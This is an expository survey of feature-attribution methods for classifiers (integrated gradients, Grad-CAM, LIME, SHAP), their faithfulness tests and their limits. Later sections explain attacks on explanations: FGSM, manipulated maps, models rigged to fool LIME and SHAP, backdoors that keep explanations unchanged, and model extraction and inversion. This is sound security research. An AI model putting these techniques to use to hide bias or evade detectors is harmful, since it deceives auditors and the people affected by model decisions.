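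DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output has risen by only 0.1. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT's score rises from 0 to 0.1.

Its weakness is that the scores depend on how a network computes its output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares two networks that give the same output for every input:

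ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The paper argues that an attribution method should have implementation invariance, meaning that networks with identical outputs always get identical scores.

### Integrated gradients

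Integrated gradients, the method that paper introduced, has this property and also copes with saturation. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Completeness holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for both equivalent networks.

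For 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3ab with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 0.65, 0.15 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley values are ½ each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to attribute everything to one input when both matter, and they added a second DeepLIFT rule for such cases. The disagreement is partly about whether an attribution should reflect that only x₁ limits the output at this input, or that the output could not have reached 1 if x₂ had stayed at 0.

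A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which usually brings the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points. Because of completeness, a user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), and add points if they differ too much. In one application, the scores showed that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accidental pattern that its developers would want to remove.

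The original paper also argued that its axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacement results with different sets of axioms. The method still requires choosing a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0 because they don't differ from it. A baseline can also be unsuitable even if the model's score for it is near zero. For example, someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but the attributions might then reflect the adversarial changes to the baseline as well as the input.

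### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image a very short way in a random direction, so that it looked the same and the network still classified it correctly, and found that the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

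M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from N(0, σ²).

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging gradients over a small window to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is that its maps look better. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, but they had no correct maps for comparison. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might affect the network's prediction, in which case smoothing would hide part of its behaviour. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain values outside the valid range for an image, which adds further noise to almost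 every map. It estimates the proportion of this noise at up to 12.6%.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps can also look nearly the same for different classes, as with the earlier maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), did separate the classes, but it worked only with a particular network design. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining them. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of feature maps Aₖ, coarse grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them up:

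wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c / ∂Aₖ(i, j), and map = ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ).

The first sum runs over all Z cells of the grid. The ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of class c. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so the map can show where a cat is but is too coarse to show details such as its whiskers.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which of two objects in a photograph a map was meant to explain. People were right 44% of the time with maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Combining guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM raised accuracy to 61%.

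Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the right animals. They took this as a sign of Grad-CAM's robustness, but they had to know which classes to request maps for. Someone who sees only the prediction "airliner" would normally request the map for that class.

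### The same gradient in an attack

Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels in a saliency map as those that need to change least to affect the score most. An attacker looks for the same thing. FGSM computes its change to the image as

d = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The saliency map uses the gradient of one class score and keeps its magnitude, while FGSM uses the gradient of the loss and keeps its sign.

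The two gradients are closely related. With the usual loss, J = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y, the chain rule gives

∇J = Σ p_c (∇S_c − ∇S_y), summed over all the wrong classes c.

Following the gradient of the loss lowers the correct class's score and raises the scores of its rivals, giving the most weight to the most probable rivals. In a two-class model with a single score, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the gradient of the score, so the saliency map and the attack use the same slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked such a model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

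FGSM discards the gradient's magnitudes because its L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately. Suppose the score has slopes of 0.9 and −0.1 for two pixels, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. Lowering the first and raising the second by the full amount reduces the score by 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. Changing the second pixel by less would not allow a larger change to the first. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the best changes are proportional to the slopes, about −0.099 and +0.011. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this version of the attack, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign.

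### Queries or gradients

| Method | Access | Typical cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Queries | 442 queries in the earlier example | None on the total |
| LIME | Queries | Thousands of queries | Best fit to the sampled masks |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 2ⁿ queries if exact, fewer with sampling | Completeness; Shapley values if exact |
| Gradient, gradient times input | Gradients | One backward pass | Exact slopes, but no completeness |
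| LRP | Weights and activations | One backward pass | Conservation, except for relevance lost to constants |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations | One backward pass and a run on the reference | Completeness, unless units multiply activations |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Completeness and implementation invariance |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 gradient computations | None on the total |
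| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | One partial backward pass | None on the total |

Using gradients instead of leave-one-out saves more computation as the input grows. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, leave-one-out needs 150,529 queries, whereas a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the values. Ancona and colleagues mention a removal method that can take hours for a single image.

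Query-only methods work with more kinds of model than gradient methods do. The output of a random forest changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to explain a prediction. Baehrens and colleagues had this problem with a classifier that assigns each flower to the species of its nearest neighbours. They trained a smooth model to imitate the classifier and used that model's gradients, so the quality of their explanations depended on how closely the smooth model matched the classifier.

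## How far can these explanations be trusted in their original use?

Researchers designed local explanations mainly to help a doctor decide whether to rely on a prediction, a developer find faults in a model, and a rejected loan applicant contest the decision. The explanations have proved most reliable in debugging, where everyone involved wants to find the fault, and least reliable in disputes, where the party that provides the explanation may prefer to hide a fault.

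### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94.0% of the messages kept out of training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

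They trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. Its accuracy on the same collection was lower, at 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, it got 69.0% right and the original only 57.3%, so anyone who went by accuracy on the original collection would have picked the worse classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people recruited online, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages, with up to six words per explanation. The four groups of 100 people differed in whether the explanations came from LIME or a simpler word-removal method, and in whether the messages were random or chosen to cover many important words. All four groups did well, and the group with LIME and chosen messages did best.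 Every group saw explanations, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation but doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

In a follow-up, people used the explanations to mark words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, each averaging 3.6 minutes per participant, about 200 words had been removed and the classifier did much better on the web pages.

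In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

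The change is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The experiment also had no good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations make people distrust models that deserve trust. And snow is an easy fault to spot, since it fills whole patches of the picture and is plainly not part of a wolf. Faults are harder to spot in explanations of heart traces. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, points out that a highlight on the T-wave could refer to its height, its shape or the length of the interval it ends.

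Users can also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and another records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The noise reading then gets a substantial score, although on its own it has no connection with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that credit such variables, and treats this as a defect. It isn't a defect for a developer, because the model does use the noise reading, but it would mislead a doctor who took a high score as evidence about the causes of a disease.

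### Deletion and insertion curves

A map can convince people without reflecting what the network computes, so researchers also test faithfulness. The earlier comparison of RISE, LIME and occlusion used a deletion curve, which should drop steeply as the highest-scoring pixels disappear. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and its curve should rise steeply.

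The model 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3ab outputs 0.9 when every feature is present. Deleting feature a first lowers the output to 0.1, while deleting feature b first lowers it only to 0.6. When no features are present, the output is 0.1. Inserting feature a first raises it to 0.6, while inserting feature b first leaves it unchanged. The deletion and insertion curves therefore both favour the order a, b, c. Leave-one-out, LIME, RISE and Shapley values all give that order, although their scores for b range from 0.15 to 0.5. The curves depend only on the ranking, so they can't show which of these scores is right.

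Deleting pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall simply because the image is unusual. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. At the last layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, gradient maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four pictures joined into a square, the maps did no better than chance at locating the picture that belonged to the class. Yet deleting their top-ranked pixels made the network's confidence fall steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness.

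### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't use deletion. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, which leaves it no better than chance on new images. If a map reflects what the original network learned, it should look very different from the maps produced for these two networks.

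Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed, whether used alone or combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data. In the earlier experiment on Grad-CAM, people had recognised objects more accurately with the combined method than with guided backpropagation alone, so helping people recognise objects is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

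Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image stays visible in the map. An analyst who looked only at the size of the scores could mistake a map from a useless network for a genuine explanation.

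*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both outline it, as there is little else to highlight. When the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model. Passing proves little either, since random noise computed from the weights would also pass by changing whenever the weights did.

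### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A loan applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this inference can fail for every method that has completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

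A model with one feature x is enough to show the problem. Completeness then leaves only one possible score, f(x) − f(x′). Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models whose output is 0 at the baseline:

| Output as x goes from 0 to 1 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
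| Rises to 1 at x = ½, then falls to 0 | 0 | Output falls |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a higher x. The third has a score of zero, although its output is sensitive to x.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

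Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the score to decide between "rises" and "falls" satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The two terms are the worst-case chances of a correct answer, one for models that rise and the other for models that fall. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no method that uses the score can guarantee a higher total.

Because worst cases may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard data sets and tested whether the methods could tell if changing a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction affected the output, and whether the feature pushed the output up or down. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad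 and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel, and few users would ask about the effect of one pixel.

The scores still have meaning despite these results. A Shapley value divides the difference from the baseline as its axioms require, but this is often not what the user wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. They recommend varying the feature and querying the model many times instead. For small enough changes, the plain gradient also gives the right answer, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

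*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the theorem unsurprising, on the grounds that a list of scores obviously can't capture a highly complex model. But the counterexamples in the table are not complex. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring whole groups instead. This avoids dividing credit that belongs to several features together, but it doesn't show what each feature contributed.

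### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Explanations can also fail when someone tampers with the input. After a prediction-preserving manipulation, the input looks the same and gets the same prediction, but its explanation is very different. According to *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to attack explanations in this way, targeting the gradient maps of image classifiers. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that such changes could make a map resemble almost any chosen pattern.

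The cause is geometric. A prediction depends on the height of the model's output, while a gradient map depends on its slope, and a surface can keep nearly the same height while its slope changes sharply. Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂).

At x₂ = 0 the slopes are 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so x₂ looks ten times as important. If x₂ rises by 0.0016, less than half the smallest colour step in an ordinary image file, its slope falls to 0, but the output changes by only 0.01. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness of real networks to curvature also, which lets the gradient change direction quickly even along a path where the output stays constant.

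A manipulated map could lead a doctor to accept a correct diagnosis but look for the wrong cause. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't prevent such manipulation. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that substantially changed the maps of two ImageNet classifiers using only their predictions and explanations. The reverse manipulation, which changes the prediction and leaves the explanation looking normal, matters mainly when explanations are used to detect attacks.

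Smoothing is one remedy. In the example, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 would average the ripple away and give x₂ a slope of about 0 both before and after the change, so the manipulation would have no effect. However, the map would take longer to compute and would hide the model's slope of 10 at the original input. Other researchers have changed the training so that gradients vary less from one input to the next, but the user then has to retrain the model before explaining it.

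Baniecki and Biecek report that averaging the maps of several methods helps when the attacker has targeted only one of the methods. But the user has to run every method, and the average no longer has a single well-defined meaning. An attacker who knows about the averaging could also target the average itself.

Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee instead. They divide the pixels into those in the top K% of scores and the rest, then recompute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image. A pixel gets a certificate if it stays in the same category often enough. With 99.9% confidence, no change to the image below a certain L2 size can then move that pixel to the other category in the smoothed map. For noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 and a required frequency τ of 75%, this size is

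R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10,

where Φ⁻¹ converts the frequency into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee covers very little. Using the full typical budget of 8/255 on every colour value is an L2 change more than 100 times as large.

RISE received the most certificates on the input pixels of ResNet-18, followed by LRP, while plain gradients and integrated gradients received almost none. The certified map also discards the size of the scores and takes 100 times as long to compute. For RISE with 8,000 masks, that would mean 800,000 queries per image. A certificate doesn't imply that an explanation is faithful, since the uninformative grid patterns from the last layer also received many.

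### A biased model that looks innocent

The owner of a model may have reason to mislead the people who examine it. LIME and KernelSHAP allow this because they query the model on artificial inputs, many of which could not describe a real person. The owner can build a model that detects these inputs and treats them differently from real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided by race or gender on realistic records and by a harmless feature on artificial ones. The explanations came mostly from the artificial inputs, so they described the harmless rule.

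One data set held the records and COMPAS risk scores of 6,172 defendants. The biased model predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature 0. After the manipulation, it gave race 0 and the harmless feature 0.42.

| Data set | LIME: harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top | SHAP: harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top | SHAP: decisions on real cases unchanged |
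|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions on real cases as the original biased models. Those built to fool SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions, so the owner would have had to give up some of the intended bias. SHAP was also harder to fool when the disguise used two harmless features, which worked 67% of the time on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one explains the output.

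An obvious fix is to query the model only on realistic inputs, so that the queries can't be distinguished from ordinary use. The auditor then needs a good statistical description of how the features vary together, and Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating many conditional averages. Using only realistic inputs also has the drawback discussed earlier, that an auditor could find a high score for race in a model that ignores race.

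In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They repeated the COMPAS experiment with models that differed in how well they recognised artificial inputs, measured by the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. SHAP began to fail at an F1 of about 0.5, and LIME failed abruptly above 0.75. The combined score also began to fail at about 0.75, but more gradually than LIME.

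Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built a model specifically to fool the product, and that they did not test how well it explains ordinary models. Multiplying the scores also seems to create other problems. If LIME gives race a score of 0, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues also assume that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but these values can be negative, and multiplying two negative scores turns evidence against a prediction into evidence for it.

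### Explanations in a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a rejected loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge its decision. It can choose among many defensible explanations, so it may not need to manipulate anything.

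Some of this freedom comes from the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A counterfactual is easier to check than a list of scores, because the model can be tested to see whether a higher income would have secured the loan. But the bank can choose a true counterfactual that leaves out whatever the applicant might object to.

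A regulator could prescribe the explanation method and its settings, but the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of cases in a diabetes data set, and their SHAP scores could differ markedly even where the predictions agreed. Retraining the same kind of network can also change the explanations. In *Signal or noise?*, attribution maps from electrocardiogram networks that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52. Each map might be faithful to its own network, but a bank could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.

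Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, including the baseline. The checklist would help other researchers reproduce a result, but it wouldn't stop a bank from trying many combinations of choices and reporting only the one it preferred.

Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner gains little from the bank's explanations. An examiner without access to the model can't check that the explanations are related to its decisions, while one with access can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for different groups on independently chosen data. Such a test would expose the models that fooled LIME, because they still discriminated on every realistic record. Bordt and colleagues concede that the test may resemble an explanation method, but the examiner designs it rather than the bank. They leave open how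 many of the legal requirements an examiner could check through queries alone.

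## What changes when an explanation has to serve as a defence?

An explanation can help defend a model in three ways. A detector can use it to flag adversarial inputs. Developers can use it in training, by penalising a model whose explanations have unwanted properties, such as changing sharply between neighbouring inputs. After an attack, an explanation can help locate the features that the attacker altered. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") gives Februus as an example of this last use. Februus uses Grad-CAM maps to find the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input.

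Even in computer security, most explanations have human readers. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) classified 75 studies and found that 58% aimed to help the users of a model, such as malware analysts. Researchers tested the explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

### Requirements for a detector

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) tested six explanation methods on four systems that detect malware or software vulnerabilities. They assumed that an analyst would read each explanation, so their criteria favour short ones. For one malicious Android app, LRP marked 14 features as relevant. LEMNA, a variant of LIME designed for security, marked 2,048, which is too many to check by hand.

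A detector could use either result, because it applies a threshold or a classifier to the explanation and nobody has to understand it. An attack on privacy has used explanations in the same way. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reports Shokri and colleagues' finding that the variance of the scores in a gradient map helps to show whether a model was trained on the input. A classifier that used the whole map did slightly better than a threshold on the variance.

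The measure of success changes too. A person needs a faithful explanation, whereas a detector needs one that differs between adversarial and normal inputs, and neither property guarantees the other. In the earlier investment model, the gradient gives exactly the right slopes, but they are the same for every investor, so they can't help a detector tell any two inputs apart.

An explanation that tells an analyst nothing can still help detect adversarial examples. SHAP gave every feature of one harmless Android app a score of zero because none of its random changes to the app had switched the model's answer to "malware". If harmless apps often got all-zero explanations and disguised malware rarely did, a detector that counted zeros could work well.

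A method that works on typical inputs may be good enough for a doctor or a developer, but a detector's inputs can come from an opponent who looks for the ones it handles worst. Warnecke and colleagues therefore require a usable explanation for every possible input, and warn that attackers may send inputs designed to corrupt or slow the computation. Randomness is another weakness. When they ran LEMNA twice on the same PDF file, some of the most relevant features in the first run received very little relevance in the second. If a detector relied on such scores, an attacker could submit the same file repeatedly until it passed.

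Computation time also matters more, because a detector needs an explanation for every input before the system can act. Warnecke and colleagues call a method efficient if it doesn't delay an expert's usual workflow. LEMNA failed even this test on the largest app, which had 530,000 features and took about an hour. In a detector, RISE's 8,000 queries per image would make each classification take thousands of times as much computation, while a gradient map adds one backward pass. Training can also take longer. Noppel (2026) found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that adversarial training took up to six times as long when it also covered attacks on explanations.

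| | Explanation for a person | Explanation for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Analyst, doctor or applicant | Threshold or classifier |
| Form | Short and understandable | Any set of numbers |
| Measure of success | Faithfulness | Separating adversarial from normal inputs |
| Inputs that count | Typical ones | The worst that an attacker can find |
| Cost | Paid for selected cases | Paid for every input |
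| After a tiny change to the input | The map should stay the same | The map should become unusual if the label changes |

Locating altered features is closer to the original use, since the map has to mark the right places. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) set the goal that if an attacker flips a prediction by changing a few features, those features should be among the highest-scoring.

### Two kinds of manipulation

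Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, f the predicted class and g the explanation. The two basic manipulations are mirror images:

- **Prediction-preserving manipulation:** f(x′) = f(x), but g(x′) differs clearly from g(x).
- **Explanation-preserving attack:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), but g(x′) ≈ g(x).

An attack that changes the explanation but preserves the prediction, such as the one by Pesce and colleagues, misleads a person who relies on the explanation map. Except at its strongest settings, that attack changed the model's confidence by less than 5% on average. An attack that changes the prediction but preserves the explanation defeats any person or detector that uses the map to check the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger also describe dual attacks, which change both.

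Explanation-preserving attacks are feasible. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents TSEF, an attack on models that classify time series, such as heart traces. TSEF makes the model output a label the attacker chooses while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. It worked on four data sets and against three explanation methods. An auditor who took a stable, plausible explanation as a sign of a sound decision would therefore have been wrong.

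Protecting a model's explanations from manipulation doesn't necessarily protect its predictions, or vice versa. Suppose a model approves an application when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and its explanation map is the gradient of this sum. The map is (1, 1) for every input, so no change to the input can alter it. But if an attacker lowers both values of the input (0.60, 0.45) by 0.03, the sum falls from 1.05 to 0.99 and the approval becomes a rejection. The map is still (1, 1), as it would be for any successful adversarial example against this model.

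The rippled model, x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), is an example of the reverse. Suppose it also approves when its output is above 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change the decision at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, so no explanation-preserving attack exists. Yet the tiny change to x₂ described in the previous section completely alters the map.

Noppel compared the two kinds of protection in experiments with Grad-CAM and four methods of adversarial training that take explanations into account. Models trained against prediction-preserving manipulations got only 0% to 15% of inputs right under explanation-preserving attacks. Models trained against explanation-preserving attacks got 32% to 38% right.

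The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers. With three of the four methods, training against prediction-preserving manipulations didn't reliably prevent even those manipulations, so there was little protection to carry over. The fourth method did make the explanations hard to manipulate, but the model's accuracy under explanation-preserving attacks was still only 3% or 15%, depending on the manipulation used in training. Noppel finds this unsurprising, because training on manipulations that leave predictions unchanged doesn't teach the model to resist attacks that change them. Models trained against explanation-preserving attacks also had explanations that were hard to manipulate, so protection did carry over in that direction.

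### Why a stable map can hide an attack

People who read a map want it to stay the same when the input changes imperceptibly. A common way to state this is that, for a small number t,

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then the distance between g(x′) and g(x) is at most t.

An adversarial example also lies within ε of a normal input, so this rule keeps its map close to a normal map. Suppose a detector turns each map into a suspicion score that changes by no more than the map does. If all normal inputs score below 0.4 and the rule lets maps differ by at most t = 0.05, any adversarial example made from a normal input scores below 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss all of these attacks, although it would raise no false alarms.

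Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that making explanations stable helps the explanation-preserving attacker. A partial remedy is to require stability only between inputs with the same predicted label, which they consider reasonable because explaining why a model predicted "dog" is a different question from explaining why it predicted "cat". A defender could also require the explanation map to change by a minimum amount whenever the label changes, but this would help a dual attacker who wants the new map to be as different as possible from the original. The large change would be a problem for a person reading the map but would help a detector.

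Even a large change in the map may not be enough for detection, because a detector doesn't have the original input to compare with. In the x₁ + x₂ example, suppose the map now explains the decision the model gave, so it is (1, 1) for approvals and (−1, −1) for rejections. The attack then reverses the map, but the new map is the same as that of every ordinary rejection. An adversarial input can be detected from its map only if that map is unusual for the new label.

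The conflict is easier to manage if the person and the detector use different maps. A system could show people a smoothed map and run the detector on a more sensitive one, but it would have to compute both.

### Three opponents

Studies of explanations and attacks deal with three kinds of opponent, and a defence against one may not work against the others. Detectors of adversarial examples are designed for an attacker who alters inputs, usually within a perturbation budget, and does not control the model.

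A model's owner or supplier may instead want to hide how it works, as with Slack and colleagues' discriminatory models with innocent-looking explanations. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) study "passive fooling", in which someone trains a model to produce misleading activation maps without affecting its decisions. They propose a version of Grad-CAM that contrasts the classes and isn't susceptible to this. A detector of adversarial inputs wouldn't catch passive fooling, because the inputs are normal.

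Someone who supplies the model may also be able to alter its inputs later. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) considers customers who outsource the training of a model. The supplier can build in a backdoor that changes the prediction whenever a trigger appears in the input but keeps the original explanation. In Noppel's method, the supplier copies the training data and adds the trigger to every copy, then trains the model further to behave normally on the originals and to produce the supplier's chosen labels and explanations on the copies. Since the explanation map then shows no sign of the trigger, a defence such as Februus can miss it.

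The third opponent uses released explanations to learn about the model, its training data or the people it assesses, without changing the model or its inputs.

### What explanations give away

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of such attacks. Thirteen cover model extraction, in which the attacker builds a copy of the model. For a linear model, one gradient reveals all the weights. Milli and colleagues tested extraction on a network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries when the network returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when it returned only labels. An attacker can also use the copy to prepare adversarial examples, as with the substitute models described earlier.

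In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private data from an explanation. The simplest case is a linear model in which the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its difference from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), so xᵢ = average of xᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ.

If the weight is 0.01 per £1,000 of income, the average income is £30,000 and an applicant's score for income is 0.15, an attacker can work out that the applicant earns £45,000. Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can reconstruct inputs exactly when the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact. For more complex models, or with approximate values, the attacker gets only an estimate. The applicant's data doesn't have to have been in the training set, so training methods that stop a model from memorising its data don't prevent this leak.

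Shokri and colleagues' attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Liu and colleagues did the same for images by altering the regions that an explanation marked as most or least relevant and watching the model's confidence. They achieved AUCs between 0.915 and 0.931 on one set of images, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% they identified only 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images. A version of their attack without explanations also clearly beat older methods, so the explanations account for only part of the result.

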